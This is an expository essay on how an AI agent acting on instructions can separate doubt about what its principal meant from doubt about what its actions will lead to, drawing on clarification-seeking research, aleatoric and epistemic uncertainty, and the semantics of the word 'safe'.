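# Conflating uncertainty about what was meant with uncertainty about what will happen

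## The two doubts and a test for telling them apart

An AI system that acts on instructions can be unsure what the person instructing it wanted, and it can also be unsure what its actions will lead to. An ordinary request is enough to show the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty, which are easy to conflate.

Suppose an AI system looks after a research archive whose only copy is on an old disk. On Friday afternoon a user types "Keep it safe until Monday" and leaves for the weekend. The system can copy files, disconnect storage, test the disk and message the user.

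The system does not know what the user meant by "safe". If the user meant "do not lose it", sending a copy to an online storage service tonight is sensible. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", perhaps because the archive holds interviews with people who expect anonymity, the same upload is close to the worst thing the system could do. The system also does not know whether the disk, which has survived other weekends, will survive this one. Resolving one of these doubts does not help resolve the other.

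The user in this story is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The agent is whoever carries out the instruction, here the AI system. Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" in nearly the same way in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. They distinguish principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should weigh without taking instructions from them. The people in the interviews would be third parties.

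Doubt about meaning is uncertainty about what the principal wanted or intended by an instruction. Doubt about outcome is uncertainty about what an action will lead to, including present facts on which the result depends. For example, whether the disk is already failing on Friday afternoon is a present fact, but the agent cares about it only because it affects what will happen on Monday. Knowing the disk's true condition would greatly improve the agent's forecast. AI research has long grouped uncertainty about present facts with uncertainty about the effects of actions. Russell (2022) recalls in *If We Succeed* that researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine would be uncertain about both, but still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly.

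Each doubt has an obvious remedy. An agent that is unsure what the principal meant can ask them a clarifying question. Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score such a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's true goal. An agent that is unsure what will happen can run a check, which is a step that gathers evidence about the world, such as a test, a measurement or a look-up. The flight-booking agent in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) can ask the traveller about dates, budget and layovers, and it can also check a database.

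The definitions depend on what the doubt is about, not on where the agent finds the answer. If the agent asks the user how old the disk is, the question is a check because the answer is evidence about the disk, even though it comes from the user. If the agent reads the user's old emails to see how they use the word "safe", it is trying to learn what they meant.

### The interpreter and the forecaster

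We can tell the two doubts apart by asking which of two imaginary helpers, neither of whom makes mistakes, could remove each one. The first is an interpreter, who reports exactly what the principal meant by the instruction and knows nothing else. The second is a forecaster, who reports what each available action would lead to but doesn't know what anybody wants. Doubt is about meaning if the interpreter's report would remove it, and about outcome if the forecaster's would.

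In the archive example, if the agent consults only the interpreter and hears that the user meant "do not lose it", it knows that an upload is acceptable but still has no idea whether the disk will last until Monday. If it consults only the forecaster, it learns that the disk will stop on Sunday morning if the agent does nothing. It also learns that if it uploads the archive, the transfer will finish by nine tonight and an employee of the storage company will open two of the files on Saturday. The agent still cannot tell whether the upload would count as keeping the archive safe.

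The forecaster's report can't use the word "safe", because a forecaster asked "Will the archive be safe on Monday?" could only ask in what sense. Decision analysts catch questions like this with what *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a textbook on business decisions under uncertainty, calls the clairvoyance test. The test imagines a clairvoyant who can accurately answer any question, even about the future, but has no special expertise. An uncertain quantity passes the test, meaning it is clearly defined, if the clairvoyant can answer without having to ask something first. The textbook's example is a company's production costs in a future year, where the clairvoyant would want to know whether the figure is in today's money and whether it includes depreciation.

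The textbook's remedy for a failed test is to define the quantity better, which works when the analyst can settle the definition with the people who need the forecast. An agent that received five words on Friday has no authority to settle the definition by itself, so it should ask the interpreter the questions the clairvoyant would need answered. It should do this before asking for a forecast, which is of little use until somebody knows which features of the result matter.

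The interpreter must also report only what the user meant on Friday, not what the user would have said on learning that the disk was about to fail. To report that, the interpreter would have to use knowledge of the disk, and the test would no longer tell the two doubts apart.

### Four instructions

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example "Find me a shirt." Suppose the agent has a shop's catalogue that correctly lists every item's colour, size, price and stock. Once the interpreter says "black, medium, under forty dollars", the agent can go straight to the shirt. The forecaster could describe what each click would bring up, but the agent already knows that, so its only doubt is about meaning. If the stock figures were unreliable, the agent would also doubt what will happen, so the test's result depends on the situation as well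 as the instruction.

"Put a clean mug on the desk" is a task from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation that Matsnev uses to test agents. Any clean mug will do and there is only one desk, so the interpreter can only repeat the sentence. The agent, however, does not know which cupboard holds the mugs or whether the first one it finds will be clean. The forecaster can remove this doubt by saying that opening the cabinet over the sink will reveal a clean mug. The doubt was therefore entirely about outcome, even though the missing facts were about the present. Matsnev also makes vaguer versions of such tasks by deleting part of the goal, as in "put a mug somewhere". The agent still does not know where the mugs are, but now it also needs the interpreter to say what kind of mug is wanted and where to put it.

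A request to an airline's AI agent for a later flight raises both doubts, because the agent has to ask the traveller what "later" means and look up which flights have seats. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows one such request through three versions of the conversation. In the first, the agent rightly asks what the traveller prefers, but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up, and the task stalls. In the second, it retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never finds out what "later" means to this traveller, and it books the wrong flight. In the third, it does both, asking about the preference and then looking up eligibility and availability.

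"Multiply 12 by 12" raises no doubt worth acting on, either about what was meant or about what will happen. Instructions this clear are less common than they seem. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several to choose from, so an agent that gives only one has read the request too literally.

### The test in software

Nobody has an infallible interpreter, but an agent can imitate one by supposing that a particular reading is correct and seeing how much doubt is left. Li and colleagues built a program that does this. A language model makes five separate guesses at the user's goal and samples four possible next actions under each guess. The program then scores every candidate action under every guess, which yields one probability distribution over actions per guess. Write p_k for the distribution under guess k, p̄ for the average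 of all K distributions, and H for entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the probability sits on a single action. Then

H(p̄) = [ H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k) ] + (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

This equation only subtracts a quantity and adds it back, but it splits the total into two useful parts. The bracket measures how much the guesses about the goal disagree over what to do next, and it is zero when every guess leads to the same distribution. The last term is the average spread that remains when the agent treats one guess as certain.

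Suppose "later" has two equally likely readings, tonight and tomorrow, and each reading points to exactly one flight. The total entropy is one bit (with logarithms to base two), all of it in the bracket. Now suppose the traveller clearly meant tonight, but two evening flights seem equally likely to be the right one because the agent hasn't checked which has seats. The total is again one bit, but all of it is in the last term. A single uncertainty score would be the same in both cases, even though the agent should ask the traveller which day they meant in the first case and check seat availability in the second.

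If the bracket is above a set threshold, the program asks the user. If not, it checks the world when the last term is above its own threshold, and otherwise it acts. The user comes first because what is worth looking up may depend on which reading is correct. Li and colleagues tested the program on 240 airline steps. A language model had proposed the correct label for each step, and the researchers had then reviewed the labels. The program scored 74% on a measure that averages performance over asking, checking and acting and penalises both misses and false alarms. A language model that simply picked one of the three scored 54%. So software can often tell the doubts apart, though far from always.

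But the test can only sort doubt that the model has. A model that never considers disk failure will show no spread over whether to test the disk, so the program will find nothing to check. This problem is probably not rare. When Matsnev had agents running on GPT-5.1 state their confidence in words, the figure they gave was higher than their actual success rate on all five sets of tasks.

Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps in simulated retail and airline service, attributing 89.1% to missing information about the world and 10.9% to missing information about what the user wanted. These figures are useful, but they depend on a rule that classifies each gap by where the agent can find the answer. A seat preference stored in a customer's profile would presumably count as information about the world, although an interpreter would report it as part of what the customer wants. Customer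 service also has well-stocked databases, so the proportions might be quite different for an agent sorting out somebody's private files.

### What follows if the doubts are different

This section examines the claim that the two doubts call for different questions and precautions, so an agent that mistakes one doubt for the other wastes its questions and precautions. For example, an agent looking after the archive might ask, "You do mean that I shouldn't lose it?" The user replies, "Yes, of course", and on Sunday the disk holding the only copy fails. Alternatively, the agent might test the disk every hour, find a fault, and save the confidential interviews by moving them to a server where strangers can read them. In both cases the agent noticed its uncertainty and tried to address it.

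OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists misunderstanding a task and making mistakes in execution under separate headings. Its example of misunderstanding is an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such misunderstandings, it advises working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. For mistakes in execution, its advice includes controlling side effects, avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, and expressing uncertainty. These headings match the two doubts only loosely, since the first also covers assistants that pursue bad goals or follow a third party's malicious instructions. Matsnev argues for the split more directly. Low confidence may come from a hard choice among similar products or from a vague request, and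 an agent should proceed carefully when the products are similar but ask the user when the request is vague.

The distinction may not always matter. Russell points out that if an agent can learn nothing more about its objective, it can average over the possible objectives and treat the average as a definite one. Doubt about meaning is then just another input to an ordinary calculation. But Russell adds that this is invalid when the agent can still get evidence about the true objective, as it normally can if its principal answers messages. That seems enough to support the thesis's claim about questions, but the claim about precautions needs a separate argument, because an agent that can no longer ask questions still has to decide what to guard against.

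An agent doesn't need to ask about every doubt about meaning, either. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an agent should simply act when some action is acceptable under every admissible reading of what the user wants. For the archive, making an encrypted copy on a second disk in the same locked room might be such an action, since it guards against loss without showing the files to anyone.

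The two doubts will sometimes overlap. What the user meant by "safe" may already include a guess about which dangers are likely, and on some points the user may not have formed any intention. The agent can also find evidence about one doubt while looking into the other. If the purchase records show that the user ordered a replacement disk on Thursday, the agent learns something about the hardware and also gets a fairly strong hint about what the user was worried about on Friday.

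## Why the usual categories of uncertainty do not separate them

Statisticians, engineers and AI researchers already divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, but this division doesn't match the one between uncertainty about what was meant and uncertainty about what will happen. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (a dice game), comes from chance in a process, while epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), comes from missing knowledge (*It's all in your head*, 2026). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of chance, a fair coin. No extra context or training data would let a language model predict heads with more than 50% confidence. A model's uncertainty about the capital of a country is epistemic, because somebody can tell it the answer.

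The usual categories classify uncertainty by whether more information could reduce it. Uncertainty about what was meant and uncertainty about what will happen differ in subject, so each can fall into either category.

### Four cases

The archive example supplies a case for each combination.

| | Doubt about meaning | Doubt about outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing knowledge (epistemic)** | A settled intention the agent does not know: the user meant "let nobody outside see it" but typed only "keep it safe". | A fact the agent could check: the disk already has damaged sectors on Friday. |
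| **Nothing yet to know (aleatoric, or close to it)** | An intention not yet formed: the user has never considered whether a colleague with a key to the room may read the interviews. | A result left to chance: lightning may or may not cut the power on Sunday. |

Classifying an agent's uncertainty as "epistemic" implies that the agent should find something out, but doesn't determine whether it should message the user or test the disk.

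The label "aleatoric" has the same problem. Nobody can find out on Friday whether lightning will strike on Sunday, so the agent's best response is to limit the damage with a second copy. The user's view about the colleague is in the bottom row only because the user hasn't formed one yet, so there is no answer to discover. An unformed view isn't really random, and the user can settle the matter by deciding.

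The standard split is still useful within the right-hand column. If the agent is unsure what will happen, it helps to know whether a check could reduce that uncertainty or the agent can only prepare for several results.

### One follow-up question, two labels

Using the table requires agreement on which row a case belongs in. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers often can't agree, because their definitions conflict even in toy examples. Suppose a model has to predict a yes-or-no event, and its training has ruled out all but two hypotheses: the event is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, which makes it as large as possible here, while others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, which makes it nearly as small as possible.

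Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve leaves some error, no matter how much data there is. One school counts this error as aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while another does not, because a curve could. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so an agent could hardly use them to choose between two remedies.

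The labels are even less stable in conversation. Suppose the agent is considering whether to ask, "Do you mean safe from loss, or safe from other people?" Given only the conversation so far, the agent has five words to go on, and it couldn't learn from further training which sense this user had in mind, so the doubt looks irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the agent could ask and get a reply within a minute, so the doubt also looks reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user has switched off their phone, the doubt becomes aleatoric again, even though neither the user's intention nor the agent's ignorance of it has changed.

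Kirchhof and colleagues take this argument from engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller thinks gathering data or refining the model could reduce it, and as aleatory (another form of "aleatoric") if not. On this view, the label depends on what somebody plans to do about the uncertainty. That is reasonable for an engineer who has already decided what to measure, but it is little help to an agent still deciding whether to ask, check or act.

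*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the difficulty more precise with a proof. In it, a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from one region, where every label is a coin flip unrelated to the bit, but the model must predict a label in another region, where the label always equals the bit. By the field's usual measure, the model's uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. A million more training examples would not reduce it, but one observation from the other region would remove it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected. The agent with the archive is in much the same position, because reading more of the disk's error log would not help it learn what the user meant.

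Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, report that Sale and colleagues defend the split between chance and ignorance and blame its alleged failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves think the terms remain useful in training, especially for choosing which new examples to collect. Sale and colleagues may be right that a consistent definition is available, but even a consistent split would put uncertainty about what the user meant in the same row of the table as uncertainty about the condition of the disk.

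### Underspecification

The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* recommends sorting uncertainty by its source instead, and cites a list by Baan and colleagues of eleven sources in language processing. For conversational agents, Kirchhof and colleagues propose a category called underspecification uncertainty, which arises when a user has not supplied all the information or has not fully defined the task.

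They describe two forms. Task underspecification is uncertainty about which job the user wants done. If t stands for a possible task, x for the conversation so far and y for the next piece of the response, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. (They write it as an integral.) A model could know exactly how to respond to every task, so that each P(y | t) is as good as it can be, and still be unsure what to write because P(t | x) is spread over several tasks. Context underspecification is uncertainty due to missing input. Their example is "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, have ambiguities like this.

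This category is much closer to doubt about meaning than "aleatoric" or "epistemic" is, but it is broader. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not know the missing context either. If somebody asks whether their disk is still under warranty without giving the purchase date, the request is underspecified, but its meaning is clear. The missing information is a fact about the disk that the interpreter could not supply. An agent that treated all underspecification as a reason to ask what the user meant would therefore ask some pointless questions.

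### How ambiguous questions became "aleatoric"

Language-model researchers did not always use "aleatoric" for unclear requests. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, May 2023) separated uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about the world. It described a hypothetical system that translates a question into a formal query and runs it on a knowledge base. The system may be unsure which query is the right translation (denotational uncertainty), or the knowledge base may be incomplete (epistemic uncertainty). This is close to the division between the interpreter and the forecaster, although a knowledge base stores facts and doesn't predict what actions will lead to. A footnote said that the paper did not address aleatoric uncertainty.

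Six months later Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, cited that paper, which Zhang had co-written, for a distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and explained that aleatoric uncertainty is often due to ambiguity. The same month Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, also used "aleatoric" this way. They argued that however much a model learns about politics, it can't confidently answer "Who is the president of this country?" without being told which country. More learning doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so it is irreducible and therefore aleatoric.

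Their method, published in 2024, generates several clarifications of a question, such as "'This country' refers to the US", and has the model answer each clarified version. Hou and colleagues attribute disagreement between the answers to different versions to ambiguity and label it aleatoric. They label the uncertainty that remains within each version epistemic. The program that Li and colleagues built for airline agents uses the same arithmetic but different names. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional one and depends on assuming that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

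That assumption fails whenever the outcome still depends on chance after the request is clear. Suppose the user has confirmed that "safe" means "do not lose it", and the agent knows that the disk has exactly a one in ten chance of failing by Monday. The method would label the remaining uncertainty epistemic, even though no information anybody has could improve the agent's forecast. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove that the labels are right only when the intent completely determines the outcome. They replace the two parts with three. Specification uncertainty is how much the best possible prediction would improve, on average, if the intent were known. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that would remain even then, and epistemic uncertainty is how far the model's own prediction falls short of the best possible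 one.

This is an improvement, but Vashurin and colleagues use "intent" unusually broadly, to mean any complete version of an incomplete input, including the full image behind a partly hidden one. In one test, they deleted the key information from a passage but left the question about it unchanged, so a fact was missing but the question's meaning was still clear. The specification score separated damaged passages from intact ones fairly well, at 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the other two parts scored between 0.52 and 0.58. On questions with several readings, the specification score reached only 0.60 to 0.67. So even a measure designed to detect unclear requests seems to be better at detecting missing facts.

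*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) still describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task. Its example is an underspecified instruction, and it recommends requesting clarification, which would reduce the uncertainty. The label makes sense if "irreducible" means "irreducible by training". But engineers use the same word for chance in what happens. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the wind load on a building, which no request for clarification can make less uncertain. An agent that borrows advice from both fields could easily prepare for a bad outcome when it should ask what the user meant.

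### Two senses of "ambiguity"

"Ambiguity" also has two senses, so it may be no safer as a word for doubt about meaning. In linguistics, an expression is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "safe" does. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this property of language from underspecification, which depends on both the request and its context. For example, "Copy the archive" has a plain enough meaning but is underspecified if the disk holds two archives.

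In decision theory, ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown. This sense goes back to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In the version of Ellsberg's problem that EconPort describes, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and win $100 if you bet on its colour. One choice is between betting on red and betting on black. The other is between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

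Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Both choices have known chances of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. But no single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who prefers red to black because it is more likely must think there are fewer than 30 black balls. Yellow wins under both two-colour bets, so preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because it is more likely means thinking there are more than 30. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people neither follow nor wish to follow the standard axioms of rational choice in such situations, but that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

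The player in Ellsberg's bet knows exactly what counts as winning, so nothing about the bet is ambiguous in the linguist's sense. To reduce Ellsberg's kind of ambiguity, the player would have to count the balls, and asking the experimenter to explain the rules again would not help. The agent faces this kind of ambiguity if it knows that the user meant "do not lose it" but has no failure statistics for such an old disk.

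### "I'm sure" and "there's a chance"

Ordinary speakers also distinguish kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, review evidence that people tend to use phrases like "I am 90% sure" for missing knowledge and "I think there's a 90% chance" for chance. In one set of studies, people relied more on their impression of the particular case when completing a sentence about how sure they were, and more on how often such things happen when completing one about the chance of something.

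The distinction appears early in life. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six placed trays to catch a block that would come through an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under each door when nobody had drawn the block yet, but most guessed and put a tray under only one when the experimenter had already picked a block and was hiding it.

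These findings concern chance and ignorance, and they don't separate uncertainty about what was meant from uncertainty about what will happen. Fox and Ulkumen open with Barack Obama's decision to order the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected compound. He put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45, and he also knew that a complicated operation might go wrong through bad luck. The first uncertainty was about a present fact and the second was about chance. Both affected how the raid would turn out, and neither was about what the order meant. Similarly, an agent could say it is "fairly sure" both that the user meant privacy and that the disk is healthy.

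They come closest to the distinction in an example about a couple. Listeners tended to associate "sure" with uncertainty about whether the couple would decide to have children, and "chance" with uncertainty about their fertility. The decision depends on what the couple want, but the listener is only predicting it and has no instruction from them to carry out. What they want therefore matters here as one more cause of what will happen.

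## The forecasts inside "keep it safe"

Even if the user told the agent exactly what "safe" meant, the agent would still have to make predictions before it could choose what to do. This is partly because calling something safe makes a claim about what could happen to it, or what it could do to somebody else.

### What "safe" adds to a sentence

"The child is safe", "The beach is safe" and "The shovel is safe" have the same grammatical form, but the child, the beach and the shovel don't need to have anything in common. Fauconnier and Turner (2002), in *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, use these sentences to argue that "safe" leads the hearer to think of dangers that suit the noun and the context, rather than assigning a property to a thing. With the child, these are probably dangers to the child. With the beach, they are dangers to swimmers, and with the shovel, perhaps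 the danger that somebody gets cut.

Fauconnier and Turner's *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (2003) breaks this into steps. The hearer first combines the present situation with a general pattern of danger to imagine a scene where the child comes to some particular harm. The hearer then contrasts that scene with the actual situation, and "safe" expresses the contrast. In the archive example, the imagined scene might be a disk that won't start on Sunday or a stranger reading an interview. The agent's job is to prevent such harm until Monday.

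The roles in the scene can change while the grammar stays the same. "Dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that somebody took measures to avoid harming dolphins, so the dolphin is the possible victim. In "shark-safe" swimming, the shark is the possible attacker. A "child-safe" room is free of the usual dangers to children. Fauconnier and Turner also show that one animal can have different roles in different contexts. "Dolphin-safe diving" could describe human divers whom dolphins protect while they look for mines, and "dolphin-safe goldfish" would make the dolphin a predator.

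The "it" in "Keep it safe" can also be either the thing at risk or the source of the risk. If the user meant "do not lose it", the archive is what could be harmed. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", the people in the interviews could be harmed, and the archive is closer to the thing that could hurt them. Similarly, someone who keeps a gun safe may be worried that thieves will steal it or that children will get hurt.

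FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the kinds of situation they describe, reflects this difference. *FrameNet Lexical Database* (Marković, Stanković and colleagues, 2021) lists "safe" under two headings. One, which PreMOn's *Risky_situation* (2006) reproduces, covers situations that are likely or unlikely to harm something of value, as with unsafe products. The other, in PreMOn's *Being_at_risk* (2005), covers whether the valued thing is exposed to harm. A speaker using the second sense can name the harm, as in "safe from loss", and the agent would have learned a great deal from two more words like that on Friday. But the harm is part of the meaning even when nobody names it. COERLL, a language-learning centre at the University of Texas, notes that danger words always presuppose at least something of value and a danger to it.

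### What the agent has to fill in

The linguists Charles Fillmore and Sue Atkins worked out a fuller list of what such words presuppose in a 1992 study of "risk". Knowles reports in *The riskiness of Risk* that they sorted some 1,770 examples from a collection of 25 million words. They noticed that the object of the verb can be a treasure, as in "he risked his life", or a disaster, as in "he risked financial ruin". *語彙記述におけるフレーム意味論* (大堀 [Ohori], 2016), a Japanese introduction to this kind of analysis, lists their eleven elements: chance, harm, victim, valued object, risky situation, deed, actor, intended gain, purpose, beneficiary and motivation.

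Fillmore later helped write a shorter version. In *Frame Integration, Head Switching, and Translation* (2016), Hasegawa, Ohara and colleagues keep four elements: a person, an action, something that person values and a possible harm. They treat chance, which they define as uncertainty about the future, as background knowledge. So on their account, understanding talk of risk requires the idea that the future is uncertain.

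These lists describe "risk", but they are easy to adapt to "Keep it safe until Monday". The agent needs to know what to protect, from which harms, for whose sake and until when. FrameNet also has an element for degree, which here means how safe the archive has to be. A trustee told to choose "safe" investments faces the same question. The four main items differ considerably between the two readings of the user's instruction.

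| | "Do not lose it" | "Let nobody outside see it" |
|---|---|---|
| **What to protect** | The contents of the files | The privacy of the people in the interviews |
| **From which harms** | Disk failure, accidental deletion, fire, theft | An outsider opening or receiving the files |
| **For whose sake** | The user, and anyone else who needs the research | The people in the interviews, and the user who has to answer to them |
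| **Until when** | Monday, when the user takes over | Monday for the disk, but longer for any copy the agent has sent elsewhere |

The last row is easy to get wrong. On the first reading, the agent has done its job if the files are intact when the user returns. On the second, a copy the agent leaves on somebody's server on Saturday could still expose the interviews on Tuesday. The first row also depends on what "it" means. If the user meant the disk itself, perhaps because a court wants the original, copying the files wouldn't protect it.

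People usually fill in such items from what they know about the situation. In Hasegawa and colleagues' example, "I wouldn't risk waiting for her", the hearer may have to work out that she is always late and that latecomers might not find seats.

### The forecasts that remain

Suppose the interpreter fills in every item and the user did mean "do not lose it". The agent now understands the instruction perfectly, but it still has to answer questions like these:

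- Will the disk last until Monday if the agent leaves it alone?
- Will reading the whole disk to copy it make the disk fail sooner?
- Will a transfer finish, and will the files arrive intact?
- Will the place that receives the copy still have it on Monday?
- Will the user be back on Monday?

The last question matters if, for example, the agent puts the copy in temporary storage that empties on Monday night. Each answer is an embedded forecast, a prediction the agent must make to carry out an instruction, even one it fully understands. If the user had meant "let nobody outside see it", the agent would have needed to predict other things, such as whether a cleaner will enter the room or whether the storage company's staff will open the files.

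The agent can replace some of these forecasts with a check. After the transfer, it can compare the copy with the original to see whether the files arrived intact. But it has to decide whether to start the transfer before it can make that comparison, and if the disk dies halfway through, the comparison comes too late.

The agent can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. Ohori reports a distinction that Fillmore and Atkins found between running a risk and taking one. Puppies in closed cars on hot days run the risk of heat stroke, but we wouldn't say they take it, because taking a risk implies a deliberate choice. The archive runs a risk all weekend, and the agent takes one whatever it does, because leaving the disk alone is also a choice.

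Protective actions can bring dangers of their own. COERLL's example is a life-saving operation that also raises the patient's risk of infection. Copying the archive is similar, because it protects against disk failure but might also cause it.

An estimate that the disk will probably survive may not be enough to call the archive safe, either. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues against the traditional definition of safety as the inverse of risk, because it leaves out gaps in our knowledge. Suppose the agent puts the chance of failure at 1% for each of two disks, using records of thousands of similar models for the first and only a guess for the second. It seems right to call the archive safer on the first disk, even though the estimates are equal. Möller developed this view with Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson in 2006.

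In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) describes a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. According to the analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. It is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is mistaken.

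If Möller and Hansson are right, the agent has to estimate how likely the disk is to fail and also judge how far to trust that estimate. Uncertainty about what the user meant is still separate from uncertainty about what will happen to the disk, because the interpreter could report that the user wanted a margin for ignorance but couldn't report how little the agent knows about the disk.

### How much forecasting an instruction leaves to the agent

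Hasegawa and colleagues separate words that describe an act, such as "eat" or "walk", from words that interpret one, such as "risk" or "manage". When we hear that somebody risked his health, we can't tell what he did. In "She risked her life by telling FBI the story", the act comes after "by". "Keep it safe" seems to work the same way. The user could have added "by copying it to the second disk", but didn't, so the agent has to choose the act. It needs forecasts to choose well.

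Instructions differ in how much of this work they leave to the agent. The following order runs from least to most:

1. **A named act**, such as "press the button". The agent only has to predict that it can carry out the act, and it usually finds out at once.
2. **A result**, such as "have a copy on the second disk by Monday". The agent must predict which method will work. If the first attempt fails on Friday night, it can try again on Saturday.
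3. **A state to be maintained**, such as "keep the room below 20 degrees until Monday". The result now has to hold all weekend, and the agent cannot undo a hot Saturday by cooling the room on Sunday.
4. **A harm to be prevented**, such as "don't let the archive get lost". The agent has to think of the ways in which the harm could come about, and it may get no warning before one of them does.
5. **A condition to be judged**, such as "if it looks risky, move it". The agent needs a forecast to decide whether the instruction applies at all, and then another about whether moving the archive would make things better.

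"Keep it safe" belongs with the fourth kind of instruction, because the agent has to maintain the absence of certain dangers. It looks like the third kind because it has the same grammar as "keep it cold", but the agent can check the temperature with a thermometer, whereas no instrument shows directly whether the archive is safe.

The order is only rough. A thermostat maintains a temperature without predicting anything, since it reacts to each small change before the room gets far from the target. Hansson describes similar engineering devices, such as the valve that lets out steam when boiler pressure gets too high. Maintaining a state therefore takes little forecasting when errors show up early and are easy to correct. A disk that holds the only copy of something and fails without warning meets neither condition.

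The order also doesn't indicate how difficult each forecast is. "Make this coin land heads" specifies a result, but an agent tossing a fair coin honestly can't predict how to get it. "Don't let the archive get lost" may be easy if five copies already exist in different cities.

With the fifth kind, wording can affect the forecast. *Should I Judge Safety or Danger?* reports that people make more cautious judgements when asked "How safe is it?" than when asked "How dangerous is it?", whatever the actual risk. If AI agents behave similarly, "move it if it looks dangerous" and "move it unless it looks safe" could lead to different actions on the same evidence. An agent could reduce this effect by asking itself about a definite event, such as whether the disk will fail before Monday.

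### Why understanding does not settle the choice

The argument that understanding is not enough has three premises:

1. Whether an action keeps the archive safe depends on what could happen to the archive between Friday and Monday.
2. The agent has to choose an action before it can see what happens.
3. A complete account of what the user meant does not include what each action would lead to, or how likely each result is.

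It follows that when the available actions could turn out differently, an agent cannot choose between them just by understanding the instruction.

A small calculation makes this concrete. Let p be the probability that the disk fails by Monday if the agent leaves it alone, and let q be the probability that copying destroys the disk before the copy is complete. Assume that a complete copy is certain to survive and that the agent cares only about not losing the files. Then it should copy them if

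p > q

and leave the disk alone if p is smaller. Suppose q is 2%. An agent that puts p at 10% should copy the archive tonight, while an agent that puts p at 1% should not touch it. Both agents have understood the user perfectly, and nothing more that the user could tell them about the word "safe" would show which of them is right. They need to know more about the disk.

The first premise is the most open to challenge, because "safe" doesn't always concern the future. The label on the tuna refers to measures somebody took when catching the fish, and a shopper can rely on it without predicting anything. A landlord might call a room child-safe because it passed every item on an inspector's list. But whoever chose the fishing measures or the list items expected them to prevent harm, so both labels rest on somebody else's earlier forecast. Nobody has given the agent such a list for the archive.

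Whether "safe" means that loss is impossible or only unlikely, an agent told to "keep it safe" has to forecast either whether anything could still go wrong or how likely loss is. *Safety Engineering* notes that in everyday language "safety" often means certainty that no harm will occur, while engineers settle for making harm unlikely. But Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use "safe" in comparative form. Their evidence of actual usage seems the better guide here, since "safer" would make little sense if everything short of certainty were equally unsafe.

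An agent can't avoid forecasting by choosing a precaution that seems to work whatever happens, such as keeping a second copy in another building, because the belief that a precaution covers every case is itself a forecast. People have been badly wrong about this. The *Titanic* had sixteen compartments, four of which could fill with water without danger. Hansson recalls that people therefore believed the ship could not sink, and that it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

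### Whether more detail would remove the forecast

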